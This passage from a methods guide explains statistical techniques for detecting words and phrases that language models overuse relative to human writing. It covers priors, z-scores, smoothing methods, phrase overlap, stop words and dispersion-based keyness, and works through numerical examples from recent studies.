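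Kessler found a similar effect when he compared 2,455 positive film reviews with 2,411 negative ones, using a prior taken from 156 plot descriptions. With a large prior, "winning", an infrequent word that occurred only in positive reviews, outranked more common words associated with those reviews. A very small prior gave nearly the same ranking as a flat one. Scaling the prior to the average document length sharply reduced the score of "and", but it also put "fun" and "entertaining" below the significance threshold.

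Kessler prefers a prior ten times the size of each corpus. In the running example, that would be 10 million pseudo-words for the model and 100 million for the human writers. With pooled frequencies, the z-scores would be 11.1 for "crucial", 6.5 for "the", 6.3 for "Brannoch" and 6.1 for "tapestry". A default that works for two similar sets of reviews can therefore work poorly for finding tics. Computing the list with priors of several sizes shows which candidates depend on the prior's size.

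### A human count of zero with a flat prior

The 45 occurrences of "Brannoch" against none in the human corpus give it a log-odds ratio of 10.71 with the flat prior of 0.01, the highest of the six. Yet its z-score is only 1.1, because the variance is

1/45.01 + 1/0.01 = 0.02 + 100

The standard error is about 10, and nearly all of it comes from the pseudo-count. The approximation assumes that counts are much larger than pseudo-counts, but here the human count is zero.

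If the name had occurred once in the human corpus, the variance would have been about 1 and the z-score 6.1, so more human use would have made the model's overuse look more certain.

Real tics also score low. A phrase that the model used 1,000 times and people never used would score only 1.4. To reach 1.96, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level, an item missing from the human corpus would have to make up about a quarter of all the words in the model text.

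The standard error is large because the data contain little information about how rare the item is in human writing. Its true frequency could be one in a billion words or one in a trillion, which changes the logarithm a lot, but at any of these frequencies the model uses the item far more often than people do. A z-score treats the uncertainty as symmetrical, as if the ratio were as likely to be much smaller as much larger.

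Larger flat pseudo-counts give "Brannoch" higher z-scores, about 4.8 with 0.5 and 6.0 with 1, so its rank depends heavily on an arbitrary constant. A pooled prior reduces this problem because an item's own occurrences in the model text raise its pseudo-count. "Brannoch" gets an α of 4.1 from the prior of 1,000,000 pseudo-words but only 0.04 from the prior of 10,000, and with the smaller prior its z-score is again below 1.96. A researcher who uses a flat or very small prior should separately inspect items that never occur in the human text.

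### What 1.96 means

If both corpora and the prior grow by the same factor and the relative frequencies stay the same, each z-score grows by the square root of that factor. For example, making all three 100 times larger multiplies every z-score by ten.

In the running example, "the" reaches a z-score of 1.96 with about 15,500 words of model text (only 31 outputs of average length) and 155,000 words of human text. With less text, the same excess would not be significant. A z-score above 1.96 therefore means that the counts are hard to explain by chance under the method's assumptions, but the difference may still be too small to notice.

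The threshold is also too low for a search through a whole vocabulary. For 100,000 candidates, the Bonferroni correction raises it to about 5.03. "Barely above a whisper" has a z-score of 4.8 and would narrowly miss this threshold, although it easily passed the equivalent log-likelihood test. The two statistics differ most when counts are small and very uneven.

Monroe and colleagues printed words in grey if their z-scores were between −1.96 and 1.96, but they acknowledged that the method does not provide a cutoff between words that matter and words that don't. Like log-likelihood, the z-score ignores clustering within texts. Counting the outputs that contain "Brannoch" instead of its occurrences would lower its z-score from 8.1 to about 2.1.

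### Taking the prior from human text

With a pooled prior, a model's overuse of a word raises the word's expected frequency. A researcher can avoid this by taking the prior from the human corpus alone. The starting assumption is then that the model uses each word as often as people do, and only the model's counts can move the estimate away from that.

With 1,000,000 pseudo-words from the human corpus, "crucial" has an α of 50 instead of 81.8. Smoothing leaves its human frequency at 50 per million words and moves the model's frequency halfway towards that, from 400 to 225. The z-scores of items that people use change little. They become 23.7 for "crucial", 14.6 for "the", 11.0 for "tapestry" and 4.1 for "barely above a whisper".

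"Brannoch" and "lanthanum" now have an α of zero, so the formula divides by zero. The researcher must set a minimum pseudo-count, and with a minimum of 0.01, the z-score of "Brannoch" is about 1.0. A prior built from human text therefore fails in the same way as a flat prior for any item missing from the human corpus, even if the item is a real tic of the model.

Kessler describes a version by the linguist Dan Jurafsky and colleagues that uses the raw counts of a background corpus as pseudo-counts. Using the whole human corpus in the running example as the prior would add 10,000,000 pseudo-words. "Crucial" would then score 10.7, "tapestry" 6.7, "the" 5.5 and "barely above a whisper" 3.3. This is the first prior so far that ranks "tapestry" above "the".

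The human text is then used twice, once in the prior and once as data, which makes the human frequencies look more certain than they are. Monroe and colleagues also reused data, because their prior came from speeches on all topics, including the abortion speeches they were comparing. They considered this acceptable because nearly all the information in the prior came from other speeches. That reasoning does not apply when the prior comes only from the corpora being compared.

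A separate human corpus would solve this problem, but it can create false tics when the model and human corpora differ in size. Suppose the model and the human writers both use a word 5 times per million words, but its frequency in the background corpus is 50 per million. A prior of 1,000,000 pseudo-words adds 50 occurrences to each corpus:

- model: 55 occurrences in 2,000,000 words, or 27.5 per million
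- human: 100 occurrences in 11,000,000 words, or 9.1 per million

The word gets a z-score of 6.6, although the model and the human writers use it equally often. This error arises because the same prior pulls the word's frequency in the smaller corpus further towards the background frequency. Kessler's version avoids the error by scaling the prior to the size of each corpus, so both frequencies move by the same proportion. Using corpora of equal size would also avoid it.

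Kessler adds that a suitable background corpus can be hard to find, that frequency lists for phrases can be unwieldy, and that such lists quickly go out of date in areas such as technology and popular culture.

### Variants in recent studies

Recent studies use all or part of the method for several kinds of comparison, but none of those described below uses the full version to compare a model with human writers. *X-Blocks* (Zadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the method only to human text, to find the words people use when they explain driving decisions in different situations.

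The closest comparison of model and human text is in *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use* (2026), which uses 62,971 human sentences and 40,785 AI sentences. It adds 0.5 to every word's sentence count, without a proportional prior or a standard error. This suits its purpose of combining evidence from many words to estimate how closely a scientific abstract resembles AI text. It scores only words found in at least five human sentences and three AI sentences. In a search for overused words, the same rule would exclude every word that people never used.

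In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) simulated a social network in which five models wrote 145,090 posts and comments as assigned characters. For each model, they compared the frequency of every bigram with its frequency in the other models' text, took the prior from all the texts combined, and ranked the bigrams by z-score.

The lists suggest that the models have distinct styles. The top phrases included "beautifully captures" and "resonates deeply" for GLM-4, "stop trying" and "just fancy" for Gemma, and "alright listen" and "strikes chord" for Magistral. For gpt-oss, an OpenAI model, they included the cryptography terms "merkle root" and "zk snark". Roytburg and Ippolito note that these reflect topic as well as style.

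The experiment rotated the characters among the models, so differences in the assigned roles are unlikely to explain the lists. But a model can write about the same subject repeatedly in any role, and a z-score does not distinguish repeated subjects from repeated phrasing. In a separate test, a classifier identified which model had written a text 92% of the time, and 90% of the time for characters absent from its training data, showing that the models' vocabularies differ from one another across roles. The classifier used many features besides these bigrams, so its accuracy does not validate individual phrases.

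A comparison between models also misses words and phrases that all the models overuse. If all five used "tapestry" 60 times per million words, its z-score would be about 0 for each model, even though people use it only twice per million. Conversely, a phrase that one model uses as often as people do could score high if the other models use it less.

*Marked Pedagogies* (2026) compares feedback that one model wrote on the same essays under two prompts, such as one describing the student as exceeding academic standards and one describing the student as not meeting them. The study takes the prior from the pooled feedback and repeats the analysis for each model. Because the essays are the same, their subjects cannot explain the differences, but the comparison does not identify words that the model overuses under both prompts. The study uses the 1.96 threshold and a minimum count of 30.

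*Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used a flat prior to compare model-written advice that led an AI agent to change its planned action with advice that did not. The paper calculated z-scores separately for a science simulation and a set of web tasks, then ranked each word by the lower of its two scores. "Without" ranked first, with scores of 38.8 in the science simulation and 34.6 in the web tasks. "Fails" scored higher in the simulation, at 48.9, but ranked below "without" because it scored only 14.7 in the web tasks.

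Taking the lower score would also help find tics, which by definition recur in unrelated outputs. A researcher could divide the prompts into two unrelated sets, score each word separately in each set and keep the lower z-score. All 45 occurrences of "Brannoch" come from one prompt, so the name would show no overuse in the other set and would drop off the list.

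## Scoring phrases of several words

Every score described so far works for phrases as well as words, because a program can fill in the same two-by-two table for "barely above a whisper" as for "crucial". But the data for phrases is worse. There are far more different phrases than different words, most phrases occur once or never in the human corpus, and each occurrence of a long phrase also counts as an occurrence of the shorter phrases inside it.

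### How thin the counts become

In *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, Massaro (2026) counted n-grams in two samples of 8 million words, one written by people and the other generated by various models.

| Length | Different items, human | Average occurrences of each | Different items, model | Average occurrences of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 122,758 | 65 | 46,260 | 173 |
| 2 words | 1,923,405 | 3.9 | 1,249,862 | 6.1 |
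| 3 words | 4,645,899 | 1.5 | 3,389,498 | 2.1 |
| 4 words | 5,892,513 | 1.13 | 4,647,626 | 1.45 |

The human sample has about 38 times as many different three-word phrases as different words. At least 87% of its different four-word phrases must occur exactly once, because the others occur at least twice each and there are only 6.6 million occurrences in total.

Phrases of every length repeat more often in the model sample than in the human sample. For example, "one of the most" occurs 2,787 times in the model sample and 870 times in the human sample. Massaro attributes the repetition to a lack of variety in the models' style. Some of it may arise simply because several models that answer the same prompt are likely to use some of the same phrases.

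The extra candidates do little harm. With Evert's conservative log ratio and the corpora of the running example, increasing the number of candidates from 100,000 to 10 million raises the minimum count for an item missing from the human corpus only from seven to nine.

Phrases missing from the human corpus are a bigger problem. If people used a phrase 0.3 times per million words, a corpus of 10 million words would contain three occurrences on average, but about one such corpus in twenty would contain none. A count of zero is compatible with any human rate up to roughly 0.3 per million. If a model uses a phrase 12 times per million words and the human corpus lacks it, the phrase could be 40 or 40,000 times as frequent in model text as in human writing.

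One way around this is to score only phrases that are common on both sides. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) ranks five-word phrases by log-likelihood, but only if they occur at least ten times in each of the two periods it compares. It also reduces words to their dictionary forms, which pools the counts of phrases that differ only in grammar. In the text that language models had modified, "paper be organize as follow" became less common and "paper be structure as follow" more common. These counts are reliable, but the rule excludes every phrase missing from one side, including some of the clearest tics.

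### Flat pseudo-counts for millions of phrases

Pseudo-counts that hardly matter for words can outnumber the real counts for phrases. Suppose a human corpus of 10 million words contains 5 million different trigrams, which is realistic given Massaro's figures. Adding 0.5 to each trigram's count creates 2.5 million pseudo-counts, a fifth of the resulting total of 12.5 million. In a model corpus of 1 million words, the same 2.5 million pseudo-counts make up 71% of the total.

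This puts the two corpora on different scales. Take a trigram that people and the model both use 300 times per million words:

- model: 300.5 occurrences in 3.5 million, or 86 per million
- human: 3,000.5 occurrences in 12.5 million, or 240 per million

The ratio is 0.36, so the model appears to avoid a phrase that it uses as often as people do. Leaving the pseudo-counts out of the totals brings this ratio back to 1, but then a phrase that occurs in neither corpus has a ratio of 10, as explained earlier. The phrases rank in the same order either way, because the totals change every ratio by a factor of 2.8. The mistake matters when a researcher applies a cut-off, such as keeping every phrase with a ratio above 3.

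It is also unclear which phrases should receive a pseudo-count. The 122,758 different words in Massaro's human sample could form about 1.8 quadrillion trigrams, and adding 0.5 to all of them would leave almost no probability for the trigrams that people wrote. Restricting the pseudo-counts to trigrams that occur in one of the corpora avoids this but makes the result depend on how much text the researcher collected.

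In *Good-Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears*, Gale and Sampson (1995) write that adding small constants to counts is simple but has no principled justification, and that the resulting estimates can be wildly inaccurate. They recommend a family of methods that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed.

### Good–Turing estimation

Good–Turing estimation uses the number of phrases with each count to correct the counts themselves. If *N*ᵣ is the number of different phrases that occur exactly *r* times, the corrected count is

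*r*\* = (*r* + 1) × *N*ᵣ₊₁ ÷ *N*ᵣ

If 8 million four-word phrases occur once in the human corpus of the running example and 500,000 occur twice, the corrected count for a phrase that occurs once is 2 × 500,000 ÷ 8,000,000 = 0.125. Such a phrase would appear an average of 0.125 times in another 10 million words of similar text, because most of these phrases are chance combinations that are unlikely to recur. Adding 0.5 raises the count from 1 to 1.5, when it should be lowered.

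The method also estimates the share of phrases in new text that the corpus doesn't contain. This share is about *N*₁ ÷ *N*, where *N* is the total number of occurrences. Here that is 8 million ÷ 10 million, or 80%. In Massaro's human sample the figure is at least 77%. A reference corpus of this size would therefore lack about three quarters of the four-word phrases in new human writing, so a phrase's absence from the corpus doesn't by itself show that the phrase is unusual.

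For large counts, the *N*ᵣ become erratic. If no phrase occurs exactly 41 times, the formula gives every phrase that occurs 40 times a corrected count of zero. The lecture notes *Statistical Estimators VI* describe the usual remedy, which is to replace the observed *N*ᵣ at large *r* with a smooth curve of the form *a* × *r*ᵇ.

A more serious limitation is that every phrase with the same count gets the same estimate. "Barely above a whisper" occurs once in the human corpus, so its corrected rate is 0.0125 per million words and its frequency ratio rises from 120 to 960. The new ratio is probably too high, because the correction is an average over 8 million phrases, most of them accidental. A phrase that a model has learned and keeps repeating is likely to be more common in human writing than most of those.

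The researcher must also divide the unseen share among all the phrases that did not occur. Nobody knows how many there are, and an equal division would give "intricate tapestry of" and "intricate tapestry lanthanum" the same probability.

### Back-off and Kneser–Ney smoothing

*Back-off* methods distinguish between unseen phrases by looking at the shorter phrases inside them. Suppose "intricate tapestry" occurs twice in the human corpus, each time before a different word, and "of" is neither of those words. "Tapestry" by itself occurs 20 times, 12 of them before "of". One version of the calculation is:

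1. Subtract a fixed discount, say 0.75, from the count of each continuation that does occur. This takes 1.5 of the two occurrences of "intricate tapestry" and sets them aside for other continuations.
2. Divide the 1.5 in proportion to what follows "tapestry" in general. "Of" follows it 60% of the time, so it gets 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9.
3. Convert the result to a rate. An expected count of 0.9 in 10 million words is 0.09 per million.

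If the model used "intricate tapestry of" 20 times per million words, the ratio would be about 220. The phrase "intricate tapestry lanthanum" has an expected count very close to zero, because "lanthanum" never follows "tapestry" and is rare everywhere. Replacing the zero human counts with 0.5 would give both phrases the same human rate of 0.05 per million words.

The version above, which always mixes in the shorter phrase, is called *interpolation*. A strict back-off method uses the shorter phrase only if the longer one is missing. It would divide the 1.5 only among words that never follow "intricate tapestry", so "of" would get a larger share, at least 1.0 instead of 0.9.

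*Kneser–Ney smoothing* uses the same kind of discount but measures the shorter phrases differently. Suppose "Francisco" and "whisper" each occur 500 times in the human corpus, "Francisco" always after "San" and "whisper" after 200 different words. Based on frequency, both are equally likely after a word that has never preceded either. Kneser–Ney instead counts how many different words precede each, which makes "whisper" 200 times as likely. This prevents a word that occurs only in one fixed phrase from making other phrases look common.

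Chen and Goodman (1998), in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, compared the main smoothing methods and found that versions of Kneser–Ney predicted new text best. Their test measured average prediction quality over a whole text. Finding tics requires accurate rates for particular rare phrases, which is harder, and a method that predicts well on average can still make large errors on these rates. Idioms are a risk because the parts of an idiom may give little indication of how common the whole is.

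Researchers already use the method to describe model text as a whole. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) built Kneser–Ney trigram models from film subtitles, Stack Exchange posts and Wikipedia. They measured how poorly each trigram model predicted what language models wrote in chats, coding sessions and essays, and counted the word pairs that never occurred in the human reference text. Rare word combinations were more common in the frontier models' writing than in good student essays.

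Clark and colleagues translated the models' sentences into Japanese and back to check whether the subject matter explained the unseen pairs. For almost all the frontier models, the paraphrases contained fewer unseen pairs, so the same content could have been expressed in more ordinary wording. This finding is about style in general and does not identify individual phrases the models overuse.

### The Antislop profile

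The Antislop study by Paech and colleagues, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, puts words and phrases into one profile of a model's habits. The procedure is:

1. Generate 2,000 outputs from creative-writing prompts posted on Reddit.
2. Count words, bigrams and trigrams, after deleting very common words, known as stop words, from the phrases.
3. Divide each item's frequency by its human frequency. For single words, the human frequency comes from wordfreq, the general frequency library described earlier. For phrases, it comes from Reddit stories and Project Gutenberg, a collection of mostly older books.
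4. Drop items that occur in the outputs for fewer than three prompts, which removes many characters' names.
5. Keep the 120 words, 40 bigrams and 40 trigrams with the highest ratios.

The highest ratios for Gemma-3-12b, a Google model, were:

| Item | Human reference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "Elara" | wordfreq | 85,513 |
| "unsettlingly" | wordfreq | 3,833 |
| "shimmered" | wordfreq | 2,882 |
| "stammered" | wordfreq | 2,043 |
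| "heart hammered ribs" | Reddit and Gutenberg | 1,192 |
| "voice trembling slightly" | Reddit and Gutenberg | 731 |
| "said voice devoid" | Reddit and Gutenberg | 693 |
| "felt profound sense" | Reddit and Gutenberg | 550 |

The figure for "Elara" is much less precise than it looks. If the model used the name 1,000 times per million words, a ratio of 85,513 would imply a human rate of about 0.012 per million. The rarest words in wordfreq's large English list have a rate of 0.01 per million, so this human rate is at the very bottom of the list, where estimates are least reliable. If the true human rate were 0.02 per million, the ratio would be 50,000. The model overuses the name enormously in either case, but the difference between 85,513 and another model's 60,000 wouldn't support any conclusions.

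The ratios for words can't be compared with those for trigrams because the human references differ. Wordfreq covers general English, so words that are ordinary in fiction also score high against it. This may partly explain why "muttered" and "nodded" were among the top 120 words for 82.1% and 73.1% of the 67 models that Paech and colleagues profiled. The trigrams had to be more frequent in the models' writing than in human stories and books, so they are better evidence of overuse.

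"Voice barely whisper" was among the top 40 trigrams for 46 of the 67 models (68.7%). Some raw counts are striking even without a comparison to human writing. One Mistral model used "eyes never leaving" 102 times in the stories it wrote for 96 prompts.

Phrases that never occur in the human text have no finite ratio. In the settings for a longer list of 2,000 overused items, Paech and colleagues give such items separate quotas:

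| Kind of item | Places for items found in the human text | Places for items missing from it |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 920 | 80 |
| Bigrams | 300 | 200 |
| Trigrams | 300 | 200 |

Missing items get 8% of the places for words but 40% for phrases. These quotas avoid having to rank an infinite ratio against a finite one, and they keep missing items from filling the list or disappearing from it. But the researchers chose the quota sizes. If only 50 of the missing trigrams were real tics, the program would still fill the other 150 places with trigrams that weren't, provided it had enough candidates.

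### Phrases inside other phrases

The phrase "barely above a whisper" contains three bigrams and two trigrams, so overusing it can put six entries on a list. Longer phrases that contain it, such as "voice barely above a whisper", add more. For example, the overlapping trigrams "can lead to" and "this can lead" are both near the top of the ArguGPT list.

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, provide a case with matched human text. They took 500 samples of British writing, gave the first 500 words of each to 13 models, and had the models continue the text. Most of the models received an instruction to keep the same style. The frequencies per million words were:

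| Phrase | Models | Human corpus |
|---|---|---|
| "testament to" | 222 | 7 |
| "a testament to the" | 163 | 0 |

The longer phrase accounts for 73% of the models' uses of "testament to". Subtracting it leaves 59 uses per million in model text and 7 in human text, which lowers the ratio from 32 to 8.4. The models therefore overuse "testament to" even outside the longer phrase, but most of the excess comes from that phrase.

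The human corpus has only about a million words, so a count of zero is compatible with a human rate of up to about 3 per million. The ratio for "a testament to the" is therefore at least about 54, but we can't put an upper limit on it from these data. The rate of 163 per million is an average over very different models. Milička and colleagues found the phrase mainly in models from several companies that were trained to follow instructions, and rarely or never in *base models*, which have had no such training. They suggest that the phrase may have spread because developers train new models on text from older ones.

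Phrases can also overlap without either containing the other. In the Czech half of the study, "jaký je váš názor" ("what is your opinion") occurred 994 times in the model text and "je váš názor na" ("is your opinion on") 990 times. The counts are so close that most occurrences probably belong to one five-word phrase. Another entry, "proti proti proti proti" ("against" four times), occurred 1,017 times because one model kept repeating the word in a single text. Because n-grams overlap, 1,020 consecutive uses of "proti" are enough to produce that count.

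A program can merge related phrases into one entry as follows:

1. Join overlapping candidates. If "jaký je váš názor na" is nearly as frequent as each of its two halves, replace both halves with the full phrase.
2. Extend each phrase by a word at either end for as long as most of its occurrences survive. "Testament to" can become "a testament to the", but probably not "a testament to the human spirit".
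3. Go through both corpora and assign each occurrence to the longest listed phrase that covers it.
4. Recount the shorter phrases from the occurrences that remain, and score them again.
5. Keep a shorter phrase as a separate entry only if it still passes the cut-off.

Working through the text in the third step is safer than subtracting totals. For example, "casting long shadows" and "long shadows across" both appear in the Antislop profiles of many models. If a researcher subtracted the counts of both phrases from the count of "long shadows", each occurrence of "casting long shadows across" would be subtracted twice.

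This procedure needs numerical limits for "most" and "nearly", and any choice is somewhat arbitrary. For example, it would extend "testament to" to the longer phrase with a limit of 70% but not with one of 80%.

### Overused phrases and overused words

A phrase can have a high ratio just because the model overuses one of its words. Scoring a phrase therefore means asking both whether the model uses it more than people do and whether the difference is larger than the model's overuse of the separate words would predict.

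If the model joined two words as readily as people do, the ratio for the phrase would be the product of the ratios for the words. In the running example, "tapestry" occurs 60 times in the model corpus and 20 times in the human one, a ratio of 30. Suppose the ratio is 1.5 for "rich" and 1 for "wool", and the phrases have the following counts:

| Phrase | Model count | Human count | Phrase ratio | Predicted from the words | Actual ÷ predicted |
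|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "rich tapestry" | 30 | 2 | 150 | 45 | 3.3 |
| "wool tapestry" | 6 | 2 | 30 | 30 | 1 |

Both phrases would rank high on a list of frequency ratios, but only "rich tapestry" is a separate habit. "Wool tapestry" would rank high only because models overuse "tapestry". The logarithm of the last column is the difference between the two corpora in *pointwise mutual information*, a standard measure of how much more often two words occur together than their separate frequencies would predict.

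The prediction is too high when the phrase itself causes the word's overuse. Half of the model's uses of "tapestry" are in "rich tapestry". Without that phrase, the word would occur 30 times in the model corpus and 18 times in the human corpus, a ratio of about 17, and the predicted ratio for the phrase would fall from 45 to 25. In the extreme case, a model might use a word only in one phrase, and the test would underrate that phrase. A low value in the last column is therefore a reason to look at the examples before deleting the phrase.

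Answering the second question also takes more data than answering the first. If each phrase occurs only twice in the human text, one occurrence more or fewer would change the result considerably. For rare phrases, there is often only enough data to answer the first question.

### What removing stop words gains and loses

Deleting stop words before counting lets a trigram cover a longer stretch of text and combines variants of the same phrase. "Voice barely above a whisper" and "voice was barely a whisper" both become "voice barely whisper". Counted separately, each variant might be too rare to appear on the list. Deletion also keeps fragments such as "of the" from taking up many places on it.

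But removing stop words can change a phrase's meaning. "Could shake feeling" is among the top 40 trigrams for 31.3% of the models in the Antislop study. The models almost certainly wrote "couldn't shake the feeling", and the negation was removed. "Could help feel", which appears in 19.4% of the profiles, probably comes from "couldn't help but feel".

Other phrases consist almost entirely of stop words, so removing those words leaves little of the phrase. "A testament to the" becomes "testament", and nothing useful remains of "one of the most". The "not X but Y" construction is also lost, so Paech and colleagues search for it separately with patterns that match a whole sentence.

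Deletion can also join words that were never part of one phrase. "Said voice low", a top trigram for 61.2% of the models, probably comes from sentences such as "he said, his voice low", where a comma separates the speech verb from the description. A program can prevent some false phrases by not letting n-grams cross boundaries in the text. Clark and colleagues treat headings, list items and paragraph breaks as boundaries. The same rules have to apply to model and human text, because models often use headings and lists where people write paragraphs.

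Counting phrases both with and without stop words avoids most of these losses. The count without stop words finds flexible phrases such as "voice barely whisper", and the full count finds fixed ones such as "a testament to the". For each entry without stop words, the program can also print the most common original wording, so that readers see "couldn't shake the feeling" instead of "shake feeling", which seems to mean the opposite.

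## Minimum counts and spread across texts

Any of the scores can rank a whole vocabulary, so the researcher also needs rules for which items to include in the list and where to end it. The usual rules are a minimum count, a minimum ratio, a significance level, a fixed list length, and a minimum number of texts or prompts. The table applies some versions of these rules to the running example.

| Rule | Tics it keeps | Other items it keeps |
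|---|---|---|
| At least 3 model occurrences | all three | "the", "Brannoch" |
| At least 50 model occurrences | "crucial", "tapestry" | "the" |
| Frequency ratio of at least 3 | all three | "Brannoch", "lanthanum" |
| *G*² above 25.3 (the Bonferroni threshold) | all three | "the", "Brannoch" |
| Top three by ratio, with 0.5 added to every count | "barely above a whisper" | "Brannoch", "lanthanum" |
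| Present in at least 10 model outputs | all three | "the" |

The example does not include the number of outputs that contain "crucial", but 400 occurrences are very unlikely to come from only nine outputs of 500 words. No single rule keeps only the tics, but the minimum ratio and the minimum number of outputs do when combined. The ratio removes "the", and the number of outputs removes "Brannoch" and "lanthanum".

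A fixed list length is risky on its own because the program fills the list no matter how many tics the model has. A top-20 list contains at least 12 other items if the model has eight tics, and leaves out at least 280 tics if it has 300.

Sönning reviewed 47 articles with a keyword analysis and found that only 19 reported a cut-off. Thirteen set one on log-likelihood and 11 on frequency, but only a few on the number or share of texts.

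He suggests basing cut-offs on what a typical text should contain. He would expect a verb typical of research articles to occur at least once per 10,000-word article on average, or 100 times per million words, and he doubts that a verb found in fewer than 10% of articles is characteristic. These limits suit a vocabulary list for students, but the first would exclude "tapestry", which occurs 60 times per million words. For tics, a researcher could ask how many outputs someone would read before meeting the item. "Tapestry" appears in one output in 36, and "barely above a whisper" in one in 167.

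### Why a minimum count is not enough

A minimum count removes the items with the least evidence, but items just above the minimum take their place at the top of the ranking. Suppose a researcher ranks items by frequency ratio, with 0.5 added to every count, and requires three model occurrences. This removes "lanthanum", but any item that occurs exactly three times in the model text and never in the human text has a ratio of 70, so it ranks above "tapestry", at 29.5.

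With a minimum of 50, an item that occurs 50 times in the model text and never in the human text has a ratio of 1,010. The minimum makes the model counts more reliable but not the human counts, and items with a human count of zero or one still rank highest.

Items just above the minimum count are also the most numerous. According to Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so about half of the words that occur at least 50 times occur fewer than 100 times. To make Juzek's list, a word had to appear in at least 20 model windows, and "introspective" ranked in the top ten with 24.

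Raising the minimum count from 3 to 50 removes "barely above a whisper", a real tic that appears in 12 separate outputs. It also removes "Brannoch", a character's name used 45 times in three stories. But one more story with another 15 uses would bring the name's count to 60 and put it back at the top of the list, because a minimum count doesn't measure how many outputs a term appears in.

### Two recent rules

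*Marked Pedagogies*, the study of automated writing feedback, combines the 1.96 threshold for z-scores with a minimum of 30 occurrences. Applied to the running example's z-scores from the pooled prior of 1,000,000 pseudo-words, this rule would keep "crucial", "the", "tapestry" and "Brannoch". It would drop "barely above a whisper", which has a z-score of 4.8 but fewer than 30 occurrences.

The study then removes stop words and words about the essay topics, keeps only words that were significant for more than one of its four models, merges near-synonyms, and takes the 20 words with the highest z-scores. Requiring more than one model protects well against accidents such as "Brannoch", but it would also remove a word that only one model overuses.

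To see how much text the lists needed, the researchers repeated the analysis with 100 essays, 200 essays and so on. The share of the top 20 words that were significant levelled off at about 90% after 300 essays and reached 100% by 600. With fewer than 600 essays, a top-20 list could therefore include words that failed the study's own test. Z-scores grow with the amount of text, so the share could reach 100% even if the words on the list changed. The researchers also found that the themes of the lists stopped changing at about 300 essays. This is better evidence of stability, although it relies on their own reading of the words.

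Rutherford and Thientong (*ThaiTrees*, 2026) set a much higher minimum. They compared four kinds of Thai text (news, Wikipedia, spoken transcripts and social media) and ranked the words of each by log-odds ratio against the other three. A word had to occur at least 10,000 times in both the target text and the rest, and in more than ten of the target documents. They explain that the count minimum stops rare words from dominating the top of the ranking, and that the document minimum keeps out words from a single prolific source.

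The minimum suits their purpose of finding distinctive common words in a collection of 247 million words. For news, 10,000 occurrences is about 256 per million words in the target and 48 per million in the rest. At those rates, a word in the running example would need 256 occurrences in the model corpus and 480 in the human corpus. "The" passes easily, and "crucial" passes narrowly with 400 model occurrences and 500 human ones.

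Requiring at least 10,000 human occurrences makes the ratios reliable, but it excludes the items with the largest ratios, which are those that models use often and people almost never use. People use "tapestry" about 2 times per million words, so it would reach the minimum only in a corpus of 5 billion words, and "barely above a whisper" would need 100 billion.

The document rule adds little when a word must already occur at least 10,000 times. A word with 10,000 occurrences passes even if it appears in only 11 documents, an average of about 900 times in each. Different documents can also share a source. The spoken part of the Thai collection has 2,505 transcripts from a small number of YouTube channels, so one host's catchphrase could appear in hundreds of documents. A phrase could similarly recur across outputs that a model wrote for the same prompt.

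### Counting texts instead of occurrences

*Dispersion* is how evenly a word's occurrences are spread over the texts of a corpus. The 45 occurrences of "Brannoch" appear in only three of the 2,000 outputs, though random placement would have spread them over about 44. "Tapestry" occurs 60 times in 55 outputs, close to the 59 or so expected by chance.

If a model names a story's hero Brannoch, later uses of the name in that story add almost no evidence about the model's habits. Egbert and Biber (2018), in *Incorporating text dispersion into keyword analyses*, proposed *text-dispersion keyness*, which ignores such repeats. It is the log-likelihood statistic computed from the number of texts that contain a word instead of the number of times the word occurs.

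"Brannoch" appears in 3 of 2,000 model outputs and none of 20,000 human texts. If the word were equally common in both, we would expect one-eleventh of those three texts, or 0.27, to be model outputs, so *G*² is 2 × 3 × ln(3 ÷ 0.27), or about 14. The table compares the scores, assuming that every text contains "the".

| Item | Model outputs with the item | Human texts with the item | *G*² on occurrences | *G*² on texts |
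|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tapestry" | 55 | 18 | 202 | 186 |
| "barely above a whisper" | 12 | 1 | 51 | 51 |
| "Brannoch" | 3 | 0 | 216 | 14 |
| "lanthanum" | 1 | 0 | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| "the" | 2,000 | 20,000 | 400 | 0 |

"Crucial" is missing because the number of texts containing it is unknown. If each of those texts used it twice, its score would be about 389, half the earlier 777 but still the highest. All three tics would then rank above the other three items. The score for "the" falls to zero because every text contains it, both the model's and the human ones.

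Egbert and Biber compared their score with four others on finding words typical of online travel blogs, and judged theirs superior. According to Gries (2021), in *A new approach to (key) keywords analysis*, two of the other four ranked words by frequency but required each word to appear in a minimum number of texts, and both did poorly. A minimum only determines which words enter the list, and every repeat of a listed word still counts towards its rank. The comparison somewhat favours Egbert and Biber's score, though, because one criterion for a good list was how widely its words are used.

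WordSmith Tools' *KeyWords*, a standard keyword program, offers text-dispersion keyness as an option. In its manual's example, "takeover" appears in 34 of 44 texts about commerce and 327 of 4,049 reference texts. *G*² is about 90 when calculated from only the two cells for texts with the word, and about 123 when the two cells for texts without it are included. The difference is this large because the word is so widespread. For "tapestry", including those cells would add only about 1.

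An older way to account for spread is to run a separate keyword analysis on each text and keep the words that score high in many of them. Linguists call these words *key keywords*. The method works badly for short outputs. In a 500-word output, one use of "tapestry" gives a *G*² of 11.8 against the whole human corpus, above the 10.83 threshold for *p* below 0.001. One use of "crucial" gives only 5.4, so an output would have to use the word twice for it to count as a keyword, and the method could miss much of its overuse.

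### What a count of texts leaves out

Counting how many texts contain a phrase hides repetition within each text, which readers notice. Suppose a phrase is in 5% of model outputs and 5% of human texts, but the model uses it five times in each of those outputs and people use it once. Its frequency ratio is 5, yet its text-dispersion score is zero. Similarly, at the highest average em dash rate in *SlopBench*, 16.5 per 1,000 words, a 500-word output would contain about eight em dashes, but it would count the same as an output with one.

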